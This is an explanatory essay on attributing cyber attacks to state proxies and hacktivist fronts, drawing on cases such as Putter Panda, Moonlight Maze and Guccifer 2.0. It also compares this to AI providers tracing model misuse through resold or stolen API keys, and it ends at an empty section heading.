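# Attributing attacks by state proxies in cyber conflict, and tracing the misuse of AI models through intermediaries

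## What is a proxy, and what is an intermediary?

Attribution, in computer security, means establishing who is responsible for an attack. Technical attribution uses forensic traces to link an incident to machines, tools, accounts and operators (the people at the keyboard, whoever they work for). Political attribution means judging which government or organisation is responsible, and deciding whether to say so. Both get harder when the attacker works through somebody else, and states have done that from the start. Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries*, a 2018 book on the hackers whom governments use, draws on Jason Healey's view that cyber conflict began in earnest in 1986, when German hackers searched thousands of US computer files and sold what they stole to the KGB, the Soviet security agency. In 2013 experts from fifteen states, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed in a United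 Nations report that states must not use "proxies" to commit internationally wrongful acts.

The companies that run AI models now have a problem that looks similar. When someone asks a model for help with a break-in or a fraud, the company can trace the request to a paying account, but that account may belong to a reseller, or to a business that doesn't know a thief is using its credentials. How much the experience with state hackers helps here depends on how alike the two situations are. Most of the vocabulary for comparing them comes from the state hacker cases.

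### Three answers to "who did it?"

In his 2016 essay *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin works through a hypothetical case. An intruder takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, who is in Greece, has broken into her computer. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's security service, the FSB. Sergey and Ivan had dinner two weeks before the intrusion. They did not discuss hacking, but Ivan mentioned that some activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble.

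One kind of attribution identifies the machine responsible for an attack. Investigators find the internet address of Karen's computer on the victim's system, ask her internet company which subscriber was using that address, and go to her home with a search warrant. On her computer they may find malware that periodically contacts an address in Greece, which gives them the next machine to trace. Each step depends on someone's records and permission. The internet company may have kept its logs only briefly, and if Karen lived in Brazil, the investigators would need help from another government.

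Attribution can also identify a person. Finding the computer in Greece does not show who was using it, since a thief could have logged in with George's credentials. Lin compares this to a fatal road accident, where knowing that John Doe's car hit the pedestrian does not prove that he was driving. So investigators look beyond the machines. In the story, a US intelligence agency that has been reading a private Chinese discussion forum for years finds that George asked there about security at the San Francisco facility eight days before the attack. A physical signature such as typing rhythm shows only that the same person carried out two intrusions, unless a database already links that rhythm to a name.

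The last kind of answer is the party on whose behalf George acted. Lin asks "who is to blame?" separately from "who did it?". One could plausibly blame Greece, where George sat, or China, whose citizen he is, or the crime group, or Russia. More forensic work on the computers will not settle which of them is to blame. Responsibility for warships is simpler to assign because states, by long convention, answer for their armed forces and mark their ships. Hackers carry no insignia, and states have no comparable agreement about who answers for them, so Lin thinks the choice depends on policy and political judgement, informed by whatever facts are known.

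Clark and Landau, in the *Proceedings of a Workshop on Deterring Cyberattacks*, had earlier separated the owner of a machine, its physical location and the individual responsible. Lin adds the party behind the individual, which is usually the one that matters in state hacking. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, find all three of Lin's levels in the 2013 report by the security company Mandiant on a group it called APT1. Mandiant identified control servers by their internet addresses, then a hacker with the alias "ugly gorilla", and finally a unit of the Chinese army. The middle level was the least certain because, according to Lin, Mandiant was confident about the online personas but far less so about the real names behind them. Investigators can apparently be more certain of the organization than of the individual, so they need not establish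 the three levels in order. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's 2015 model of attribution also has a strategic part that forensics cannot supply.

How far someone needs to trace an attack depends on what they plan to do. A network administrator who wants to stop the attack needs to identify only the machine it came from. A prosecutor needs to identify a person, and a foreign ministry considering sanctions needs to identify a government.

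### Acting for a state, or alongside it

"Proxy" has no universally accepted definition, and Maurer (2016) devoted an article to sorting the diverse existing ones. The shortest is his own, "actor B acting for actor A". *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026), a Chatham House study of Russia's war on Ukraine, starts from that definition. It defines cyber proxies as non-state actors who carry out malicious operations under "varying degrees of state direction, sponsorship or alignment".

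A definition of "proxy" based on "alignment" with a state is broad. A group that attacks Ukrainian websites because its members admire the Kremlin is aligned with Russia, even if nobody in Moscow has heard of it. The broad definition is practical because, as Hakmeh and colleagues describe, the companies that track hackers sort them by what they can observe, such as the choice and timing of targets or tools that several groups share, and seldom see a group's relationship with a state. But attribution disputes are about that relationship, and a sympathiser has no sponsor to find. It is therefore clearer to use "proxy" only for an actor who acts for a sponsor, and "sponsor" for a party that supports or directs actions another takes for its benefit.

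A front, by contrast, is a persona or group that claims to be independent but that the sponsor runs itself. Fronts often pose as hacktivists, people who hack for a political cause. Security analysts at Google Cloud think the idea of disguising state activity as hacktivism is at least a decade old.

*Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a joint advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and more than twenty partners, describes three groups that illustrate the differences. NoName057(16) looks like a front. The agencies assess that an organisation acting for the Kremlin created it as a covert project, and that the organisation's staff built the attack tool, ran the group's Telegram channels and chose the targets. Cyber Army of Russia Reborn looks more like a proxy. Russian military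 intelligence, the GRU, probably supported its creation and paid for tools, but its administrators had their own interests, and by September 2024 they were unhappy with the funding. They and an administrator from NoName057(16) then formed Z-Pentest, which used the same methods without GRU involvement. On that account, Z-Pentest merely shares Russia's aims, as do most of the pro-Russian groups the agencies have watched.

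These labels are open to dispute. On the day of the advisory, the US Justice Department announced an indictment alleging that the GRU "founded, funded, and directed" Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which would bring the group close to being a front. The indictment also treats Z-Pentest as another name for that group, so two documents published by the same government on the same day conflict on whether Z-Pentest has a sponsor. An indictment is an allegation, and the advisory qualifies its claim about the GRU with "likely", but the conflict illustrates how hard it is to tell where a state's involvement ends.

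Sponsors also differ in how tightly they control a proxy. *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (Weber 2018), a review of Maurer's book, describes the book's three types of relationship. A state delegates when it gives a task to a group it controls, as the United States does with contractors. It orchestrates when it gives money and logistical help to a group that already shares its goals, as Iran has done with students who used to hack on their own. It "sanctions" when it knowingly tolerates a group's activity, which Maurer thinks is typical of how former Soviet states treat their criminals. (The Justice Department calls NoName057(16) "state-sanctioned" but evidently means something much stronger.) It is doubtful whether a tolerated group is a proxy, because a gang that the police leave alone gets something of value from the state but may be doing nothing on the state's behalf.

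Network engineers use "proxy" to mean a server that forwards traffic, a sense that Hakmeh and colleagues expressly exclude. Maurer's full definition, which Weber quotes, begins by calling a proxy "an intermediary". In the AI setting, "intermediary" instead means anyone who, knowingly or not, stands between the company that runs a model and the person the model serves.

### Plausible deniability

A government with capable hackers of its own may still prefer to use someone else's so that it can deny the operation. The classic statement of deniability is NSC 10/2, a US directive of June 1948, which the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs* reproduces in part. The directive told the CIA to plan its covert operations so that outsiders would not see the government's involvement. If someone uncovered an operation, officials should be able to "plausibly disclaim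 any responsibility".

That calls for secrecy and a fallback for when secrecy fails, and a proxy is especially useful as the fallback. Investigators may trace the machines and even name the hacker, but the state can reply that he is a private citizen who acted on his own. Investigators have then answered the first two of Lin's questions but not the question of blame. *Implausible deniability and escalation in the gray zone*, a study of how US military cadets react to deniable attacks, describes deniability as obscuring information about which actors took which actions, and treats cyber operations and proxy organisations as two common ways of doing so.

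Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that plausible deniability "barely existed even in its supposed heyday" and has little place in this century. If they are right, a proxy will rarely fool a well-informed opponent, but it can still be useful to its sponsor. Hakmeh and colleagues point out that proxies help to shield both the Russian state and individual hackers from sanctions, and that the legal threshold for attributing a private group's conduct to a state is high. Even a denial that no minister believes may keep a case below that threshold. But the sponsor can never be sure that its role will stay hidden, and Lin sees that uncertainty as the basis for any deterrence.

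### How a request reaches an AI model

Most people who use an AI model reach it over the internet rather than running it on their own computer. The company that runs the model in data centres is called the provider. In the simplest arrangement, a person signs in to the provider's own website or app and types a question, with no intermediary. The provider sees both the question and the account it came from.

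Software connects to a model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program can call on another. For example, a firm that wants a model to sort its customers' emails writes a program that sends each email to the provider through the API. Each request includes an API key, a long secret string that the provider issued when the firm opened its account. The provider's system looks up which account the key belongs to, returns the model's answer and adds the cost to that account's bill. Anyone who has the key can use it, so the provider can tell from the key alone which account to charge, but not who sent the request.

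Other companies can join the chain at several points. Large cloud platforms, which rent out computing power, also sell access to models that other companies developed. Customers sign up with the platform and pay it directly, so the platform holds their details, and how much the model's developer can see depends on its agreement with the platform. Wrappers are applications that pass their users' requests to another company's model. A homework tutor or a tool for drafting contracts may be a wrapper. To the provider, all the pupils who use the tutor look like a single customer, and only the tutoring company can tell them apart. A relay, also called a transfer station, resells model access by forwarding requests through accounts it controls, and adds little of its own. A relay's customer may be a wrapper with its own users, so the chain can have several links.

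None of this applies to models that developers publish for download. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer sends no requests to a provider, so there is no account to trace.

Different people may hold the three roles behind a request. The account holder is the person or firm in whose name the provider bills the request. The operator is whoever typed or sent it. The end user is the person or organisation whose purpose it serves. When someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, one person holds all three roles. At an advertising agency, the account holder is the agency, the operator is a junior copywriter, and the end user may be a shoe company that has never dealt with the provider. Karen in Arkansas was in the account holder's position, and investigators reached her first only because her name was on the internet bill.

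### Two cases

Suppose a ministry official chooses a foreign port and pays for an attack on its website. A group calling itself Northern Tide then announces on Telegram that it knocked the site offline to protest an arms shipment. Suppose also that a thief steals a dental-supply firm's API key and sells it to a relay. One of the relay's customers writes a request for help breaking into a hospital's network. An AI provider notices the request, which carries the dental-supply firm's key.

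| | Northern Tide | The dental firm's key |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The computers that flooded the port's website | Usually the relay's server, the last stop before the provider |
| Name that investigators meet first | The group, which wants the credit | The firm, which pays the bill |
| Operator | A member of the group | The relay's customer |
| Responsible party | The ministry | The customer, or whoever the customer works for |
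| Decision | Whether a government should accuse the ministry in public | Whether to cancel the key, warn the firm and look for the sender elsewhere |

In the port's case, investigators have a confession, but they must still establish whether the group carried out the attack and whether the protest was its own idea. The provider has only a name on an account, so it must first find out whether the firm had anything to do with the request. It may never get as far as asking whether a foreign state is behind the relay's customer.

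A proxy usually knows its sponsor, but an intermediary may know little or nothing about the person using it. Someone at Northern Tide took the official's money and was told which port to attack. An intelligence service could intercept those messages and payments, or that person might fall out with the ministry, as the administrators of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn did with the GRU, and talk. The dental firm knows nothing about the person who wrote the request and could not help the provider even if it wanted to. The relay may know little more than that somebody paid. However, according to the Justice Department, NoName057(16) recruited volunteers around the world to run its attack software and paid the most active of them in cryptocurrency. Some of those volunteers may not have known whose project they had joined. A relay may also know its customers well and prefer not to identify them.

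## How do investigators get from technical traces to a government?

The Q Model is one of the best-known accounts of how investigators attribute cyber attacks. It comes from Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, published online in December 2014 and in print in 2015. They describe attribution as a process that reduces uncertainty by degrees, and they dispute three common beliefs: that the internet's design makes attribution almost impossible, that investigators either solve a case or don't, and that evidence is easy to understand once found. They also argue that attribution "is what states make of it", because governments decide how much effort to put into it and how much certainty they need before acting.

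Rid and Buchanan based the model on published cases and on interviews and group discussions with analysts in governments and security companies. The analysts disliked checklists because every investigation takes a different course, so the model is a map of questions instead of a procedure. Rid and Buchanan did not test whether teams that use it make fewer mistakes, but practitioners do use it. For example, Zeltser starts from its three levels in *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*.

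### The layers of the Q Model

The "Q" stands mainly for "questions", and the diagram of the model is shaped like the letter. The round part holds three layers of analysis, and the tail represents communication, the stage at which a team presents its findings to others.

Analysts on the technical layer ask how the attack worked. Those on the operational layer ask how the attacker organised it, what it required, and what sort of group could have carried it out. On the strategic layer, senior analysts and officials ask who is responsible, why they did it and how to respond. In the invented case of the port, technical analysts would establish which computers flooded the website. Operational analysts would look for earlier attacks with the same tools and draw up rival explanations, such as a protest by sympathisers or a paid job. Officials would then judge whether the ministry ordered the attack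 and what it hoped to gain.

Investigators can start on any layer. An intelligence service may hear of a planned intrusion before anything shows up on a network, and technical analysts may return to their files after someone proposes a new theory about motive. Rid and Buchanan also want leaders to challenge the findings they receive. They suggest that a separate team should repeat the whole investigation if the stakes are high enough.

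The model includes communication because senior officials see only a small part of the work, and the public sees less. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details makes an accusation more credible, lets outside experts add evidence and helps other organisations defend themselves. It may also prompt the attackers to shut down. They contrast two American statements. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, described the Shamoon virus, which had disabled 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and a few paragraphs later mentioned Iran's activity in cyberspace. The press took this as an accusation, though he gave no evidence for a link. The Justice Department's May 2014 indictment of five Chinese army officers named the victims and described the stolen files, and the government's claims gained credibility even though it published few forensic details.

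This process is usually divided into technical and political attribution. Technical attribution covers the technical layer and the part of operational work that links separate attacks to the same operators, while political attribution covers the strategic layer and communication. This division obscures the middle of the process, where analysts combine forensic findings with intelligence and regional knowledge and weigh competing explanations.

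### Evidence, and how easily attackers can fake it

Most investigations begin with an "indicator of compromise", a trace of malicious activity on a computer or network. It may be an internet or email address that analysts already associate with attacks, or a hash, which is a signature that software calculates from a file and that changes only if the file does. It may also be a pattern of behaviour, such as repeated deceptive emails to junior staff followed by unauthorised connections between computers. Addresses and hashes are good for detecting an intrusion, while a pattern of behaviour sometimes also resembles the habits of a particular group.

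An attacker's computers and domain names can be more informative, depending on how the attacker got them. A hijacked machine, like Karen's in Arkansas, leads investigators to an innocent owner. If the attacker rented a server, the hosting company may have registration details and logs. Equipment the attacker owns and maintains may reveal a physical location. Groups often reuse servers to save effort, which lets investigators link attacks, but two groups may also share a server.

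Shared code raises a similar difficulty. Researchers concluded with reasonable certainty that the same developers wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the spying tool Duqu, because the two shared important modules whose code was not widely available. But many attackers use the same common tools, so finding one reveals little about who carried out an attack. The security company FireEye has described "digital quartermasters", suppliers that equip several hacking groups with the same software. In such cases the shared code identifies the supplier, and investigators still have to find out which customer carried out the attack.

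Investigators widely use attackers' working hours to support a theory they already hold. According to the 2014 indictment, the Chinese officers' malware checked for instructions during business hours in Shanghai and stopped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Rid and Buchanan call such patterns "easy to fake", and Buchanan pointed out in an interview with Lilly, a podcast producer, that a group that works round the clock has no such pattern.

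Language is also fairly easy to fake. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Spanish computer settings, imitations of Spanish newspaper sites and Spanish slang in a spying tool called Careto, whose control servers were mostly in non-Spanish-speaking countries. Kaspersky's researchers thought a non-native speaker was very unlikely to have used the slang. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes the attackers had not planned for it. Kaspersky's *Threat actors master false flags tactics to deceive victims and security teams* (2016) lists language strings and timestamps among the clues that attackers plant to mislead investigators.

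Mistakes can be much stronger evidence, since they reveal what the attacker was trying to hide. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used in a post containing an email address with his real name. Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing published evidence generally came from such mistakes.

The choice of target seems harder to fake than language, because stealing the wrong things to mislead investigators takes time away from stealing the right ones. Stolen credit card numbers suggest criminals, and stolen documents on military strategy suggest an intelligence agency. Malware used in an operation that came to light in 2014 searched for the terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". Technical difficulty can also shorten the list of suspects, although a capable state can imitate amateurs. Building Stuxnet required precise information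 about the Iranian plant and probably centrifuges of the same type for testing, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments.

Finally, analysts consider the political context. When the Gauss malware was found in Lebanese banks in 2012, observers suspected that it was meant to detect money laundering by Hizballah. This context can narrow the list of suspects, but it can also bias investigators. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few Saudi Shia activists carried out the Shamoon attack. The investigators might assume that Iran ordered it, even if the evidence didn't connect the activists to Tehran. An attacker who wanted to frame Iran would rely on the same assumption.

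### Why certainty falls, and how much

Analysts can often work out how an intruder got in from the files left behind, but those files don't reveal whether a government wanted the intrusion, or why. Rid and Buchanan therefore expect uncertainty to grow as the analysis moves from technical to political questions. The link to a government can be particularly weak where many kinds of hackers coexist. The Atlantic Council's *Untangling the Russian Web* (2022) warns against assuming that the Russian government controls every cyber operation that comes from Russia, because its involvement with hackers varies.

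An invented example gives a sense of how quickly doubts add up. Suppose investigators think there is a 0.9 probability that they have identified the right operator. If they have, they put the probability that he worked for the organisation they suspect at 0.8. If they are right about that too, they think there is a 0.6 probability that the state directed the organisation in this attack. Every one of these judgements is more likely true than false. For the whole account to be correct, though, all of them must be true, and the probability of that is:

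0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.43

So the account is more likely than not to contain an error. Further forensic work on the operator would not help much, because even complete certainty about him would raise the result only to 0.48. An intercepted message that raised the last figure from 0.6 to 0.9 would bring the result to 0.65.

This is why Rid and Buchanan stress what intelligence officers call aperture, the range of sources an investigation can draw on. Forensic traces from an intrusion provide little context however closely analysts study them, but an intercepted phone call between the people who ordered it may reveal their motive.

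The probability that the state is responsible can be higher than 0.43, because the state might have used a different operator or organisation from the one the investigators suspect. If there were a one-in-four chance of that whenever their account was wrong, the probability would be about 0.57. That explains how a company like Mandiant could be surer of a Chinese army unit's involvement than of the names of the people in it.

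Nobody can measure figures like these. Rid and Buchanan warn that people with mathematical training may be tempted to formalise security problems, and that "abstraction can conceal a lack of insight". One of their examples is the widely used Diamond Model, which, as TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* explains, divides an intrusion into adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. They think its mathematical notation may suggest more precision than analysts have, and that no technical routine can calculate an attribution. The invented chain is useful for seeing where certainty is lost, but a ministry that announced a 43 per cent probability would be claiming more certainty than it had.

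They recommend careful wording, in the tradition of Sherman Kent, a pioneer of American intelligence analysis, who wrote in 1968 that estimating "is what you do when you do not know". Analysts use words of estimative probability, such as "likely" or "almost certainly", to show that they are making a judgement and roughly how firm it is. Governments use these words too. In a February 2024 advisory included in CISA's *Russia State-Sponsored Cyber Threat*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners assessed that the hacking group APT29 is "almost certainly part of the SVR", the Russian foreign intelligence service.

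"High confidence" describes how well a judgement is supported, not how probable it is. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* describes a US intelligence directive, ICD 203, that sets a standard process for expressing both confidence and probability. The security company Sophos follows the American scale, and its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* defines high confidence by sound argument, consistent reporting from several good sources and few gaps. An analyst with excellent sources could therefore be highly confident that a state's involvement was only likely. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study of government statements by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some mention evidence or probability, and that few give a level of confidence or likelihood.

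### From a nickname to an army unit: Putter Panda

Rid and Buchanan think investigators often need to identify a person before they can identify an organisation, since hackers have no uniforms or markings. One of their main examples is a June 2014 report by the American security company CrowdStrike on a group it calls Putter Panda, which had spied on US defence companies and European satellite and aerospace companies since at least 2007.

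CrowdStrike's *Putter Panda* (2014) begins with the group's malware, which took instructions from servers at certain domains. Somebody had registered several of these domains with email addresses containing the handle "cpyy". Another domain, cpyy.net, was registered to Chen Ping, which CrowdStrike thought might be the person's real name because it fitted the initials. A blog under a similar handle belonged to a man born in May 1979 who gave his occupation as "military/police", and another blog placed him in Shanghai.

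He had also put photographs online. One, in an album called "dormitory", showed a room with two hats in the background that looked like those of Chinese army officers. The hats inspired the title of CrowdStrike's shorter account, *Hat-tribution to PLA Unit 61486* (2014). The same album and another, called "office", had pictures of a building with large satellite dishes outside.

The analysts needed one more clue to find the building. Someone using the handle "httpchen" had registered another domain that controlled the group's malware in 2008, and the following year the registration details changed to include a street address in Shanghai. Satellite images of that area showed an office building and dishes that matched the ones in the albums. (In their brief account of the case, Rid and Buchanan mention only the photographs at this step.)

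A Chinese government web page about theatrical performances gave the same street address for the army's Unit 61486. According to a published study of the Chinese army, this unit, a bureau of the army's signals intelligence department, was in the same district and its work seemed to involve satellites. That work fitted the kinds of companies Putter Panda had attacked. CrowdStrike attributed the group to Unit 61486 with "high confidence".

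The evidence for the building is strong because the photographs, the domain record and the web page come from different places and agree. The evidence about Chen is weaker. Registering a domain isn't the same as breaking into a company, and CrowdStrike, which describes him as the person responsible for the registrations, admits that it has no "smoking keyboards". Buchanan told Lilly that a person may work for a government without hacking on its behalf. FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical than CrowdStrike about the value of researching online personas.

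CrowdStrike also checked when the attackers had built their malware. The build times tended to fall within Chinese working hours, but the company called the pattern "not conclusive". One file was dated July 2013, but somebody had apparently submitted it to a public malware-scanning service in January of that year. The attackers had evidently changed some of the dates.

The last step in this case is unusually short because an army unit is part of the state. If the photographs had led to a private contractor's office, CrowdStrike would also have had to show that the contractor was working for the army at the time, an extra step that investigators of proxies nearly always face.

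### When the traces run out: Moonlight Maze

Moonlight Maze was the American code name for a series of intrusions into the Defense Department, NASA, the Department of Energy, universities and defence contractors. Rid and Buchanan consider it the first large-scale case of one state breaking into another's computer networks, and use it to show the value of investigating broadly. Bob Gourley, who was intelligence director of the Pentagon's new task force for network defence, tells the story in Spyscape's podcast episode *Moonlight Maze*.

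In the summer of 1998, a contractor at an air force base in Ohio noticed that someone had logged in at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The account's owner denied logging in. The FBI led the investigation, which found intrusions going back to 1996. The intruders often had real passwords, used tools common among hackers, removed traces of their activity and moved stolen data through computers in several countries.

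The investigators found clues to the intruders' location. The intruders worked on a schedule about nine hours ahead of the United States, which fitted Moscow but also the Middle East. Bait files, which carried hidden code that reported back when someone took them, helped trace some connections to an internet company in Russia. An analyst worked out that certain commands had originally been written in Cyrillic, though Gourley could not rule out a decoy. Even if all these clues were genuine, they suggested only that the intruders were in Russia and did not show whether they worked for anyone.

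Gourley's team then compared the stolen material with what US intelligence knew about foreign governments' priorities. Gourley says it was "almost an exact match" for what Russia wanted its spies to collect, and didn't match the interests of Iran, Iraq, North Korea or China. A mentor sent him to the papers of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the West in the early 1960s and described how his service, the GRU, used civilian scientists to help collect technical information. That gave Gourley a theory to test with new intelligence. According to Rid and Buchanan, the task force also drew on human sources, intercepted communications and past aerial or satellite images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. Gourley concluded that the GRU was "probably" responsible.

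The FBI was furious because it was preparing for a possible criminal trial and did not want anybody to treat the case as foreign espionage without evidence. Gourley considered every plausible adversary, then collected information that might confirm or refute each theory. A court would not accept an intelligence assessment as proof of guilt, but the Pentagon couldn't wait for a trial before deciding how to defend its networks.

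In April 1999, after the Justice Department's side won an argument over whether to ask the Russians directly, a team from the FBI, the Defense Department and NASA flew to Moscow. According to a cable from the FBI (1999), the main aim of the investigators' plan was to attribute the intrusions so that those responsible could be prosecuted. According to Gourley, a general from the interior ministry brought out logs of the intrusions on the first day, and an American agent checked them against the date of an incident he remembered. Then all cooperation stopped, and the visitors spent the rest of their stay touring the city. Gourley believes the ministry had just found out that the operation belonged to the GRU. This is plausible, but he is inferring it from the sudden change in the Russians' behaviour.

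Much of this depends on the memory of one participant, Gourley. Rid and Buchanan interviewed former members of his task force and thank him in their paper, so their account doesn't independently confirm his. The comparison of the stolen data with Russian priorities, the most persuasive part of the case, remains partly secret.

Later research, in which Rid took part, suggests how much forensic evidence alone could have established. The intruders had hidden behind a hacked server in Britain, where the administrator, working with the police and the FBI, secretly recorded their every keystroke. He kept the machine, and researchers from Kaspersky and King's College London eventually obtained about six months of logs. They wanted to know whether the Moonlight Maze hackers had become Turla, a Russian-speaking group that is still active. Securelist's *Penquin's Moonlit Maze* calls the evidence for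 this circumstantial and any conclusion premature. The researchers could see what the intruders typed but had too little information about what the intruders did afterwards.

### Can only states do this?

Rid and Buchanan conclude from cases like Moonlight Maze that only states can draw on enough sources to be confident about who is behind the most advanced operations. Yet they acknowledge that nearly all the evidence in their paper comes from company reports, and companies publish the most useful and detailed attributions. CrowdStrike traced activity to a particular building in Shanghai without intercepting anyone's calls. The company describes its mission in Dark Reading's *Putter Panda* as providing "government-quality intelligence" to private customers, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

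The claim and the evidence are compatible if companies mostly catch careless attackers. Chen, for example, posted pictures of his office. The makers of Stuxnet, one of the most sophisticated operations ever discovered, left nothing comparable. Researchers studied its code in great detail, but Buchanan told Lilly that the technical evidence was not enough to identify a government. He thought the most credible attribution came from David Sanger, a *New York Times* reporter whose sources in Washington told him that the United States was probably involved, along with Israel. Sanger worked outside government, but he needed sources close to the government that had probably carried out the operation.

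Maurer has said that even among states, very few can attribute cyber operations with high confidence. A government with a small intelligence service may depend on its allies or on the same company reports that everyone else reads.

A security company mainly sees its clients' networks, so two companies can study the same campaign and reach different conclusions. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a paper for the Virus Bulletin security conference, points out that analysts' descriptions of attackers vary with their team's "visibility, position and incentives". It also complains that the industry has a "counterproductive obsession with attribution", sometimes because customers are eager to accuse somebody.

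A state with better information may still fail to convince people, because much of that information is secret. After hackers attacked Sony Pictures in late 2014, the FBI soon blamed North Korea but published little evidence. Some security companies had data that seemed to contradict the FBI, and other critics refused to accept its word without more proof. The government eventually released more evidence. Attackers can exploit such doubts. According to The Cipher Brief's *False Flags in Cyberspace*, they may forge traces less to fool intelligence services, which can look beyond the forensic evidence, than to weaken public confidence in what governments say.

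Rid and Buchanan's claim is therefore most convincing about what a handful of states know, rather than what those states can prove to others. Outsiders can't test it properly because the best government attribution work is classified.

Even a well-equipped state may lack the people to investigate. Experienced forensic analysts are scarce, and organisations assign them according to visible damage, so a quiet theft may never get a full investigation. Investigators may also lack time. Gourley's team worked for months before naming the GRU, but a government in a crisis may have to respond within days.

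The attacker's skill also matters. Careful attackers leave fewer traces, and Rid and Buchanan expect them to take longer to identify. They are still optimistic, because they believe that attackers "reliably make mistakes" and that a perfect cyber attack is as elusive as a perfect crime. But they could study only operations that somebody had discovered and written about, so their sample might leave out attackers who made no mistakes.

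## How have hacktivist fronts been unmasked?

A hacktivist front needs attention, so the people behind it publish boasts, stolen files and sometimes videos. Investigators have exposed several fronts by comparing this material with what they knew about the attacks. In other cases, a government has announced who was behind a group without showing how it knew. Some groups that look like fronts may have no sponsor.

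### Why states pose as hacktivists

Hacktivist fronts appeal to states partly because they offer deniability. In *Hacktivism Offers Plausible Deniability for State-Backed Cyber Actors* (2025), Stratfor, which analyses political risk, expects these fronts to let governments attack targets they would normally leave alone for fear of the consequences. It also expects states with few resources to use them more often.

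A front also lets an intelligence service publicise an attack. The victim may keep quiet about the damage, and the service can't boast under its own name. *Hacktivism In Russian Cyber Strategy*, an article that sorts Russian groups by how far the state controls them, argues that Russian services use fronts to tell the public that an attack took place and succeeded. *APT44* (Roncone, Black and colleagues, 2024), a report by Google's security company Mandiant, adds that the GRU's online personas make the war in Ukraine look popular and the GRU's hackers look more powerful than they are. Analysts at Google Cloud cite a similar case involving Iran, a destructive attack on Albania's government in 2022 that was claimed by a supposed hacktivist group called HomeLand Justice.

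Some groups try to frighten individuals. Solntsepek, a Telegram channel that Mandiant connects to the GRU, had long published personal details of Ukrainian soldiers and security staff before it started calling itself a hacker group in 2023. *The Pro-Iran Hacktivist Ecosystem 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company DomainTools, describes a pro-Iran group that has reportedly published lists of people who work in critical industries.

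All this costs little. A Telegram channel is free, and anyone can rent a service that carries out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. According to DomainTools, a group called 313 Team said it had used a rented service in May 2026 against Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system. The attack required no special skill and affected update services that many businesses rely on.

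### Five types of Russian proxy

Hacktivists are only one kind of actor a state can use. Hakmeh and colleagues sort Russia's cyber proxies into five types and estimate how much control the state has over most of them.

| Type | What they do | State control |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned proxies | Carry out tasks for an intelligence service, with some freedom over timing, methods or tools | High to medium |
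| Tolerated criminals | Extort money, avoid Russian victims and sometimes help the state; examples are the ransomware groups Conti and LockBit | Medium |
| Mercenaries and contractors | Write malware or break into particular targets for pay | Medium |
| Ideological hacktivists | Flood or deface websites and spread the Kremlin's message | Low to medium |
| Commercial suppliers | Knowingly rent out servers, build tools or launder money | Willing business partners, with no level given |

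People who run influence campaigns are another category, which overlaps with all of these. Groups also change type or belong to several types at once.

"Medium" seems too high for criminals whom the state merely tolerates. The typology also covers only non-state actors, so it has no row for a front that intelligence officers run themselves. Hakmeh and colleagues list XakNet, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn and NoName057(16) as ideological hacktivists, which they call "primarily self-directed". *Hacktivism In Russian Cyber Strategy* classes XakNet and Cyber Army of Russia Reborn as intelligence services in disguise, and puts NoName057(16) in a middle category of groups with government connections. The published evidence about these groups mostly supports the article's classification, though it suggests even more state control of NoName057(16) than the article does.

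### Guccifer 2.0

On 14 June 2016 the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, announced that Russian government hackers had broken into its network. The next day a blogger called Guccifer 2.0, who said he was Romanian, claimed to have done it alone. An indictment from the Justice Department (2018) alleges that GRU officers invented him to cast doubt on the accusation against Russia.

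The best evidence in the indictment is a set of internet searches. Prosecutors allege that on 15 June the officers logged into a Moscow server that the GRU's Unit 74455 used and managed. Between 4:19 and 4:56 pm Moscow time, they searched for phrases including "some hundred sheets", "think twice about" and "company's competence". Guccifer 2.0's first post appeared at 7:02 pm and contained many of the same words. "Think twice" is a common phrase, but "some hundred sheets" is much more unusual, and finding both in the post within hours of the searches is hard to explain as coincidence.

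Prosecutors also used payments and shared machines to connect two supposedly unrelated personas, DCLeaks and Guccifer 2.0, with each other and with the hackers. In spring 2016 the officers allegedly used one pool of bitcoin to buy an account with a VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address, and to lease a server in Malaysia. The server later hosted DCLeaks, a website that published stolen emails and was presented as the work of "American hacktivists". In July the officers used the VPN account to log into Guccifer 2.0's Twitter account. They had opened that VPN account from a server they also used to register domains for the break-in.

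If the allegations are true, Guccifer 2.0 was a front in the strictest sense, a persona run by the GRU itself rather than by a hacker it paid or directed. But the indictment came two years after the post, and it does not explain how investigators learned what someone had searched for on a server in Moscow. A security company examining the victim's computers could not have found those searches. This is the kind of case Rid and Buchanan had in mind when they stressed aperture.

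### Leaks within a day of the attack: XakNet

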